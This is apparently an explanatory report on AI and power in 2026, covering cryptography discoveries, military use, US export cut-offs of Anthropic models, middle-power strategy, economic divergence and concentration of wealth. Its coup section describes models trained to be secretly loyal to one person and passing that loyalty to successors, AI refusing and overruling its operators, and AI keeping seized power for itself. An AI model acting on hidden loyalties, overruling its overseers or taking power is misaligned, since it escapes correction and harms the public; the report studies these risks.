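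On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found their results. One paper describes an attack that would need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice methods, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

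The attack does not break the two main American standards of this kind, according to a panel of cryptographers in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises everyone to keep moving to the new methods. NIST, the American standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

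Officials seemed more worried about other, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. In the same week, they cited these discoveries in urging organisations to switch faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency said they were separate from Anthropic's, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). Outsiders can't tell how serious the discoveries are or how many governments already know about them.

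Knowing about a weakness in encryption that nobody else has noticed is itself a first-mover advantage. The discoverer can read its rivals' messages, and rivals who believe their messages are safe have no reason to take countermeasures. The discoverer also needs no new fleet or factory that a satellite could photograph. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication on the internet, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published it.

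Pruet and colleagues worry that AI will make such secrets harder to keep. A capable enough system can discover a mathematical fact without stealing it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) gives a small example. Claude took less than half an hour that month to work out where the unexplained numbers behind some American encryption standards had come from, which people had wondered about for years.

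A weakness that an AI finds in encryption might stay secret only until a rival's AI becomes equally good at mathematics. If the rival is eight months behind, the discoverer might have eight months to exploit it. The discoverer's own banks and armed forces would probably still be using the same encryption when the rival found the weakness too. That gives the discoverer a strong reason to warn its own side early, but rivals would learn from a public warning that there is a weakness to find.

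### AI in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 shows what AI can do once a military uses it. Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Human analysts would need an enormous staff to examine the evidence for each target thoroughly at that pace.

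One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

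Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

None of the competing explanations concerns whether the Americans had the best model. If the intelligence was out of date, a faster system could have led to a mistaken strike sooner. If officers ignored warnings or trusted the software too much, the army needed better procedures and perhaps more time. A better model might have detected the error, but this would have helped only if it had newer information and someone acted on its warning.

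The war is also weak evidence about a conflict between great powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and American forces would have had far better aircraft and missiles even without AI. The number of targets American forces struck doesn't show how much of their success came from Maven, or what would happen against an enemy with similar technology.

### From a better model to a stronger army

Armies are often slow to put new AI into service. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* reports that the US military can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier. It argues that forces need the best models less than they need models that suit the task.

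Such delays can use up the whole lead. Suppose an American company releases a model eight months before a Chinese company matches it, and the American military takes twelve months to approve it. When American forces start to use the model, the Chinese equivalent is four months old. If China's military approves its model within those four months, neither military will be ahead.

Anthropic thinks governments could deploy a new capability within weeks, which is more plausible for hacking than for drones or artillery. Faster approval would preserve more of the lead but leave less time to find mistakes like the one officials describe at Minab.

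In some tasks, a slightly better model may bring a sudden advantage. Pruet and colleagues give military planning as an example. Some moves look attractive until one thinks far enough ahead, so a system that can see a few steps further than its rival can set traps that the rival can't detect. This would help most in campaigns where events are predictable, though Weisiger would answer that competent enemies avoid being predictable.

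### Signs that a lead had become decisive

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. An American lead over China alone would not be enough, because Russia would still have its weapons.

Some steps towards such an advantage would be visible, including the deployment of thousands of interceptors in orbit or sensors across whole oceans. An especially informative sign would be interceptors becoming much cheaper than the missiles and decoys they had to stop, because missile defence would then begin to favour the leader. Nuclear powers might also rapidly build more launchers or stop relying on submarines, though this might show only that they feared such an advantage.

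Political behaviour would be stronger evidence. If a nuclear power gave up territory or accepted a new government because of a threat it couldn't answer, the old limits on coercion would have failed. Pressure over trade or a distant conflict would prove much less, since nuclear weapons have never prevented such pressure.

A decisive cyberattack would have to disable a well-defended country's armed forces and keep them disabled while engineers made repairs, which takes more than finding thousands of flaws. Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use all its capabilities. For conventional war, the best evidence would come from a conflict between two armies with similar weapons but very different AI. If the army with better AI kept winning after the other had adapted, its advantage would come from more than surprise.

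The most worrying kind of lead might produce none of these signs. Lalwani asks what a president would do if advisers reported that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe them, and nobody could test the claim without attacking.

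## Which countries get access to advanced AI

Most countries have no prospect of building the best AI themselves. An American or Chinese lead matters to them mainly because it affects which systems they can use, what they pay, and who can cut off their access.

In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) argue that the main divide is between the United States and China on one side and all other countries on the other. The two countries hold about 90% of the world's computing power, employ 70% of its top machine-learning researchers, and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could adopt inventions gradually and catch up. Winter-Levy and Leicht fear that the leaders' advantages in AI will compound too fast for that, and that even France, India and Britain could end up as dependent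 customers.

They also point out that nobody can stockpile access to AI. A country that imports oil or fighter jets can keep a reserve in case the supplier turns hostile, but a company using a frontier model sends every question to a data centre someone else controls. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. Countries without frontier AI would still suffer its harms. A hospital, for example, might need a very good model to defend its computers against a criminal using a second-rate one.

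Others made similar arguments in late 2026. The columnist Gideon Rachman warned in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that American and Chinese dominance of AI would worsen the problems of smaller nations that were already dangerously dependent. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), Vashistha added that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it.

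American companies have the best models and mostly keep the parameters private, while Chinese companies publish the parameters of models that are some months behind. Other countries rely on the United States for the best AI and can fall back on Chinese models if they lose access. In June 2026, the American government withdrew access to the best AI from its allies as well as from China.

### The cut-off of June 2026

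Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that around the start of June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On June 9, the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to selected customers.

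The partner countries' access lasted less than two weeks. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both new models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

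Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little to judge by.

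Access came back in stages. On June 26, the government let some American companies use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a limited group. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access on July 1, and the government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 too.

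The interruption lasted 19 days and did little visible damage. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so foreign users mostly switched to models one generation older. In February, Winter-Levy and Leicht had observed that few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI yet. A similar order would do much more harm once they depend on it.

### Export controls on a model

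The US government used export controls, which it had previously applied to AI chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known US use of these controls against a particular frontier model.

The order applied to foreign citizens inside the United States through "deemed exports". If a company lets a foreign citizen in California use a controlled technology, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. To obey without switching the models off, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of every user, including people who used its models through another company's software.

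This made the order disruptive for Americans, which may be one reason it didn't last. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems call frontier models. Once they have done so, the government could cut off foreigners, or the citizens of one country, with much less disruption at home next time.

The legal basis for limiting GPT-5.6 is less clear. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI acted at the government's request. Winter-Levy and his colleagues write that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" the company. A June executive order had set up a voluntary framework that let the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But a company may not feel free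 to refuse a request when it has just seen a competitor lose its best product.

The order applied to citizens of allies such as Britain and Japan exactly as it applied to Chinese citizens, and the first customers to regain access were American.

### How compute, investment and use are distributed

The most convenient comparison of countries is *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), in which the White House Council of Economic Advisers collects figures from Epoch AI, Stanford, Microsoft, the World Bank and others.

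| Measure | What it counts | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, May 2025 | Performance of known clusters of AI chips, by location | United States about 74% |
| Private investment, 2024 | Private money put into AI | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion |
| Large AI systems, up to 2024 | Models about the size of GPT-3 or larger | United States 154 of 331 |
| Best models, late 2025 | Countries with a model in the top 200 | Seven; the last, Israel, is 11 months behind the United States |
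| ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | Visits to the ChatGPT website | United States 19% |
| Generative AI use, 2024 | Share of worldwide use, by national income | Middle-income countries 50%, low-income countries under 1% |

The investment figures make the United States look much further ahead of China than it is. China's government was expected to spend about $56 billion on AI in 2025, and adding that to the private total would reduce the American lead from twelvefold to less than twofold. The computing figures come from a sample that covers only 10–20% of the world's clusters. They also show where the chips are rather than who uses them, and a company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia.

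The use of advanced AI is spread much more widely than its production. According to Anthropic's data, people in Israel and Singapore use Claude more per head than people anywhere else, though neither country builds frontier models. A country's wealth seems to affect its use of AI more than whether it leads in AI development. Microsoft found that AI adoption rises closely with national income, and it attributes the gap to differences in electricity, data centres, internet access, language and digital skills. According to the World Bank, high-income countries, with about a sixth of the world's people, accounted for about half of all use in 2024.

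All these measures of use are incomplete. Anthropic's data cover one company's customers. Website visits leave out phone apps, and so does an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study that found poor countries lagging in AI activity on Windows computers. This omission is serious because many people in poor countries have a phone and no computer, so the true gap in everyday use may be smaller than these figures suggest. The figures also don't distinguish a student asking a question from a company that has rebuilt its accounting around AI, though the company's use matters much more for growth.

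Two countries dominate the building of AI, as Winter-Levy and Leicht argue, but the gap in its use is mostly between rich countries and poor ones. Singapore is not one of the two, but it is one of the rich countries where AI use is high, at least while American companies are free to sell to it.

### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy and his colleagues think a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the frontier premium, their term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four possible scenarios.

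| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

*Chokepoint World* is close to what proponents of the dominance view expect. In it, huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, the leading companies learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. As models become more dangerous, security agencies push to restrict them. Allied governments might negotiate access for some of their agencies, but the public would lose access to the most powerful systems. Winter-Levy and his colleagues see the beginnings of such a regime in the June cut-off.

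A country's best protection is to control something the AI leader needs, such as the chipmaking equipment made by the Dutch company ASML. Winter-Levy and Leicht add that the need has to be continuous. Chipmakers always need ASML's machines and expertise, whereas a country that has sold its training data has nothing left to withhold. India could therefore gain lasting influence from its large stores of data from professional services, or sell them off piecemeal and get very little.

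Few countries have a company as important to chipmaking as ASML. Forethought suggests that the others host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, and use so much frontier AI that a company would lose heavily by cutting them off. The June order suggests that heavy use may not protect them, because the order came from the government and Anthropic obeyed it the same day, even though that meant cutting off its American customers too. Local data centres don't make a country fully independent either, because models need updates from their developers and chips eventually need replacing.

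A country could also ally itself with one of the leading AI powers, as Britain has with the United States. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers this reasonable for states with urgent security threats or little technical capacity, but warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in a dispute over food standards. Malaysia instead seeks both American and Chinese investment, which works well while markets are open but badly if the world splits into blocs.

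In *Tiered Access*, the best models are still much better than the alternatives, but they improve slowly, so other countries have time to negotiate and perhaps to build their own models. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but their models trail the American and Chinese leaders, and large businesses and security agencies will usually prefer the better foreign product. A single country probably can't spend enough to change this. In a June 2026 interview introduced by Tom Reed, Anton Leicht proposed that a group of allied democracies build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years.

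That is $125 billion a year, a little more than all American private investment in AI in 2024. Allies could afford it, but American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2024. A four-year project also makes much more sense when progress is slow. If the frontier moved quickly, the allies might finish with a model several generations old. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly for pooling. It says that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some choice between the two.

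In *Transform or Die*, AI progresses quickly, but having the best AI gives a country only a small advantage. Almost anyone can get AI nearly as good, so a national model would add little. Countries compete to reorganise quickly around machines that keep improving. South Korea, Japan and Germany might do well, since they have the factories and engineers to turn better AI into better products. Countries whose companies and laws change slowly would fall behind even though nobody had denied them access to AI.

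*Adopt for Advantage* is the calmest of the four worlds and the closest to Ding's account of past industrial revolutions. In this world, technology is cheap and changes slowly, and a country gains by using it well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend this strategy to middle powers, arguing that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

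The frontier premium depends on the task, so late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of these worlds. Chinese open-weight models are almost as good as the best American ones at routine office work but clearly worse at hacking. A German ministry could therefore be in Adopt for Advantage when it processes forms and in Chokepoint World when it defends its network. It makes sense to plan for the two separately, using cheap models for office work and seeking guaranteed access to frontier models for cyber defense.

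The leader's incentives also depend on what AI is good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that a government can keep a system to itself if the system's main value is military. If the main value is economic, the leader can't benefit much without spreading the system through its own economy, and preferably its allies' economies.

Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy and his colleagues favour strategies that work in several. They think influence over the AI supply chain is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could have known how much it would gain.

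By October 2026, Leicht was arguing that Europe could combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replied that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its dependence. She also mocked the idea that frontier models are at the core of all value. Much of this dispute is about how much more valuable frontier models are than second-best ones. Europe has little reason to risk deeper dependence if second-best models are good enough for its factories, but otherwise those factories may lose to competitors that took that risk.

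### The cost of adopting late

Poorer countries have fewer of these options, and for them slow adoption could matter more than a ban. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates the welfare loss from a delay. Its author makes grants there to speed up growth in poor countries.

The model treats an economy as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. As AI improves, the share of tasks that machines do rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The higher the share, the faster the economy grows. Poorer countries follow the same path some years later. While growth is speeding up in the leading countries, the income gap widens even though the delay stays constant.

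The delay comes largely from wages. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves money. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halved every three years and wages stayed the same, it would take about 14 years to become worth buying there. In general, the model sets the delay at

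delay = halving time × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where the cost disadvantage is how much more expensive machines are, relative to workers, than in the leading country. A tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time give a delay of about ten years. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity, which makes machines more expensive still.

In the central scenario, leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and end up growing at 18% a year, while poorer countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay, though people there would still be much richer than they are today. Each year cut from the delay would be worth $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of current annual world output.

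Most of this result follows from two of the assumptions. A country that grows at 18% for ten years multiplies its income by 5.2, while one that grows at 2% multiplies it by 1.2, so waiting ten years leaves a country with less than a quarter of the income it would otherwise have had. If AI raised growth only to 5%, the same wait would leave it about 25% poorer. In a survey cited by Coefficient Giving, AI experts predicted roughly 5% growth for 2050 in a rapid-progress scenario, and economists predicted less. The IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa adds only about 4% to output over ten years. The $42.6 trillion estimate therefore applies to a world in which machines can do nearly all work, including physical work.

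The ten-year delay is easier to defend. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and mobile phones six to eight years after. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and they are far cheaper than robots. The delay could even be too short. In the model, every country eventually automates as fully as the leaders, but many places still lack reliable electricity more than a century after its invention.

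In Coefficient Giving's analysis, the fivefold gap becomes permanent if growth stays high everywhere. If the boost fades in the leading countries first, the others catch up while their own growth is still boosted. Poor countries could also catch up if later growth came mostly from ideas they could copy for free, but the model gives little reason to expect that, because so many of AI's gains come through expensive machines.

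### The White House's view of divergence

The Council of Economic Advisers also asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It deliberately leaves AGI out of its analysis. The forecasts it collects for narrower AI range from about a 1% increase in output to a 45% increase, mostly over ten years. Even the highest is far below what Coefficient Giving assumes.

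Coefficient Giving also describes divergence as an enormous loss that policy could reduce, while the Council describes it mainly as a contest that the United States should win. The Council ends with American tax cuts, deregulation and technology exports, and has no comparable plan for the countries that fall behind. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the question of divergence again in April, alongside the aim of "establishing global supremacy through technology exports".

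The Council does offer other countries a way to take part through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. The Council finds it unsurprising that members' economies have grown by 2.5% a year, compared with 1.1% for the G7. But it measures that growth from late 2022, about three years before the partnership existed, so the figures can't show that joining makes a country grow faster. The United States may have chosen partners that were already growing fast.

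### The case that poorer countries will catch up

According to research cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, the cost of a given level of AI performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $1.20 in two years. The newest models don't get cheaper in the same way, and Winter-Levy and Leicht note that each generation has needed more computing power to run. Falling prices therefore help countries that can make do with older models.

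Open-weight models make access more secure because no foreign government can switch off a model that a hospital in Ghana, for example, has already downloaded. The hospital still needs a computer that can run it. The Council also suggests that poor countries might skip a stage, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first building landline networks. Most of their people could use AI through smartphones connected to data centres elsewhere.

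Low wages discourage some uses of AI more than others. A robot in Lilongwe has to compete with a worker who costs $2,000 a year, but an AI tutor could provide teaching that pupils would otherwise go without. Where skilled people are scarce, AI that supplies their knowledge can be worth buying even if ordinary wages are low. Poor countries might therefore adopt AI quickly in education and medicine but slowly in construction and manufacturing.

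Forethought makes a broader case for optimism. Davidson points out that most of the workers, machines and materials AI needs are outside the United States, so if other countries keep access to the best models, a large share of the gains should go to them. This would help Germany more than Malawi, which has few factories for AI to improve.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Better data on how people use AI at work would help most. Surveys would have to cover AI use on phones and ask how much of people's work AI does, because poor countries can catch up in the number of users without catching up in productive use. Earlier technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. If low-income countries' share of AI use rose well above 1%, and companies there were using it to produce more, the ten-year delay would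 look too pessimistic.

Growth rates will eventually provide clearer evidence. The gap Coefficient Giving describes would require leading economies to grow far faster than they have historically, which hasn't happened yet. If it does, poorer countries will need to speed up within a few years to avoid most of the loss. By the same rough arithmetic, a five-year delay would leave them about half as rich as they could have been, rather than less than a quarter as rich.

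Regular tests of open and closed models on the work that companies and governments need done would give middle powers the best evidence of whether they need a frontier model of their own. If the open models kept up on everything except hacking, few countries would need one. If the next American restriction exempted allies, that would suggest that siding with the United States helps a country keep its access. An order covering every foreigner would strengthen the case for pooling money or finding another source of leverage like ASML.

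## Which people and companies gain power from advanced AI

A country can lead the world in AI while only a few of its people control the technology. In the United States, a handful of companies decide who may use the best models, and the companies' owners collect the profits. Even if the American lead never lets the United States dominate another country, it could make some Americans far more powerful than the rest.

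### What the leading companies control

AI companies use their best models before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to release, with a review before each step. Until release, OpenAI decides who benefits from what the model can do.

A company can also share an unreleased model with partners of its choice. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). A proof like this harms nobody, but early access to a model unusually good at trading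 shares or running election campaigns would give a partner a large advantage over competitors, who might never learn about the access.

The companies have also become very rich. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). In November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026).

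OpenAI, which had the first hugely popular chatbot, has fallen behind. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue then stalled at an annual rate of about $50 billion, largely because its new model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion.

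ChatGPT's head start protected OpenAI's commercial lead for less than four years. But the lead stayed within a very small group, because it passed to Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded. A newcomer would struggle to match the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to future spending. Investors and chip suppliers also have some power over AI companies, which need their money and chips to train new models. OpenAI had trouble raising $20 billion in late 2026, even after lowering its target.

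### Whether one company could outgrow the world

Davidson's essay for Forethought ends with a scenario in which a single company produces more than the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals, then using its better algorithms to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its competitors.

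The company would then control almost all of the world's best cognitive labour, but it would still need factories and machines. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it couldn't buy more than half of that before its rivals caught up, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

In Davidson's example, a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its machines double in number every month, nine doublings leave it with $512 trillion of physical capital, more than everyone else has. If they double only once a year, as Davidson originally expected soon after AGI, the same growth takes nine years. He later added that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI.

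A company has one advantage over a country in this scenario because it can more easily refuse every sale that would spread its technology. Davidson still considers the scenario unlikely, and the assumed starting sum of $1 trillion is generous. Anthropic's record share sale raised about a twelfth of that, and a company starting with the amount Anthropic raised would need between three and four extra doublings to reach $1 trillion.

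The government would also have to stand by while a private company acquired enough industry to arm itself. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the government would not wait that long. A company could ignore such an order only if it had some way to resist the state.

### How a small group could seize power

People who want to seize a country illegally have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. A coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

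*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the protection that comes from leaders needing people who might refuse their orders. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of government could replace them with AI that obeyed him personally, and could defend each replacement as a way to save money.

Someone with enough control over a model's training might also make it secretly loyal to him while it appeared to serve its users. If the armed forces and ministries then adopted the model, it would be working for him throughout the state. AI systems that helped design their successors could pass this loyalty on, so one act of tampering might affect many later models.

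A few people with sole access to much better AI could use it to plan, hack and develop weapons, as if they had a huge expert staff that never leaked. They might not need to place their AI inside the government to seize power. These people could be politicians, generals or company executives. An alliance between government and company leaders might be especially dangerous, because it would combine legal authority and armed forces with control of the models.

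A group planning a coup needs an advantage only over the other institutions in its own country, and only for as long as the coup takes. A lead of a few months might be enough, even though it would be too short for economic dominance. A successful coup could also prolong the country's lead over other countries. Davidson thinks that a small group in full control of the leading country would be much better at stopping its technology from spreading.

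### Safeguards against a coup, and their limits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the developers' own executives. Developers would publish these rules and let independent teams search the models for hidden loyalties. Strong internal security would keep any one person from secretly retraining a model. Several institutions would have access to the most powerful systems, so nobody could use them unobserved.

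They also want governments to set rules for how the state and armed forces use AI, and to avoid merging the leading AI projects into one unless necessary. A single national project might be easier to protect from foreign spies, but whoever ran it would have no domestic rival. Some policies for winning a race against China could therefore make a coup at home easier.

Outside checks on AI companies are only beginning. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and it would help against secret loyalties only if the auditors could examine the models that the companies use internally and how those models were trained.

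There are good reasons to doubt that a coup of this kind is close. Armies still consist mostly of people, and if organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, every government will need human soldiers for a long time and legislators will have time to respond. Competition also helps, because a group loses sole access to a capability once another company matches it. But this is a weaker case for delaying the safeguards, since a hidden loyalty would be much easier to prevent than to find after thousands of offices had installed the model.

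The rule that AI must refuse illegal orders is also hard to apply, because both sides in a constitutional crisis usually claim to be acting legally. An AI system that judged wrongly could paralyse a legitimate government, and one that often overruled its operators would be harder for people to correct. If AI systems refused only flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order to cancel an election by force, they would make fewer mistakes but could still allow a gradual takeover.

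People who plotted to seize power with AI would also put themselves at risk. They would have to give the AI great authority and remove the people who might have supervised it, and if the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. An AI that reliably did what its operators wanted would remove that risk, so progress on alignment could make human coups more attractive even as it made AI takeovers less likely.

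### When machines earn most of the income

AI could also concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. Most people live mainly on wages, which employers pay because machines need workers. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would end this arrangement.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is of little use without a worker to hold it, so as the rich accumulated capital, each new machine earned less and workers' wages rose. In developed countries, the owners of capital have received between 20% and 40% of income. But if robots could do every job, owners could keep adding machines without needing workers to use them,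 and their share would approach 100%.

Ownership is very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes, which would gain little value from automation.

For example, two households might each earn $60,000 a year in wages, but one might have $100,000 invested and the other $1 million.

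| Situation | Income with $100,000 invested | Income with $1 million invested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of $60,000, returns of 5% | $65,000 | $110,000 | 1.7 |
| Wages halve, returns rise to 10% | $40,000 | $130,000 | 3.3 |
| Wages disappear, returns of 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10 |
| 30 years after wages disappear | $18,000 | $574,000 | 32 |

The last row assumes that the poorer household saves 20% of its income and the richer one saves 60%, so their investments grow by 2% and 6% a year. If they saved the same share, the ratio would stay at 10.

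The poorer household needn't become poorer. If automation raised returns to 65%, the household would earn as much from its $100,000 as it once did from wages and investments together. Trammell and Patel expect returns far above today's, but a household with no savings would still receive nothing.

The rich may also be able to buy better investments. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which ordinary savers mostly can't buy into, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. By the time the public could buy shares in Anthropic, the company was worth more than $1 trillion, and the gains up to that point had gone to founders, employees and private investors.

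### Albrecht's objection and the problem of taxing capital

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the share of income going to capital, but he distinguishes a rise to 60% or 70% from a rise to 100%. For capital to receive all income, machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to grow forever without its return falling below what savers require, which he puts at perhaps 3–5% a year after wear and tear.

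Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes machines obsolete. Suppose a $100 machine earns $30 a year. If it loses 10% of its value annually, the owner keeps $20. If better machines raise that loss to 28%, the owner keeps only $2, and savers stop adding machines. In Albrecht's middle scenario, capital takes a larger share than today, but the growth of capital eventually levels off and people still earn wages.

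Trammell and Patel think a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that while people still work, such a tax would lower wages by discouraging investors from buying the machines that make workers productive.

Both could be right about different periods. A heavy capital tax could hurt workers during a long transition but help them once their wages had vanished. Governments that wait, though, may find the tax harder to collect, because higher returns would let investors shift their capital abroad faster. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new investment in a low-tax country instead of a high-tax one needs about a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Owners might also become rich enough to block the tax.

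Trammell and Patel suggest some measures that would affect fewer people or slow growth less. Governments could tax large inheritances and add money to small ones. They could also make it easier for small savers to pool their money, or require the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year.

### Whether voters would still matter

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect people to lose political power along with their wages. They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less need for educated, healthy taxpayers, and many such governments neglect their people. If AI systems did most of the work, governments and companies would have a similar reason to stop investing in the public. Drago and Laine recommend preventing AI disasters without concentrating control, spreading AI tools that make ordinary people more productive, and strengthening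 democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

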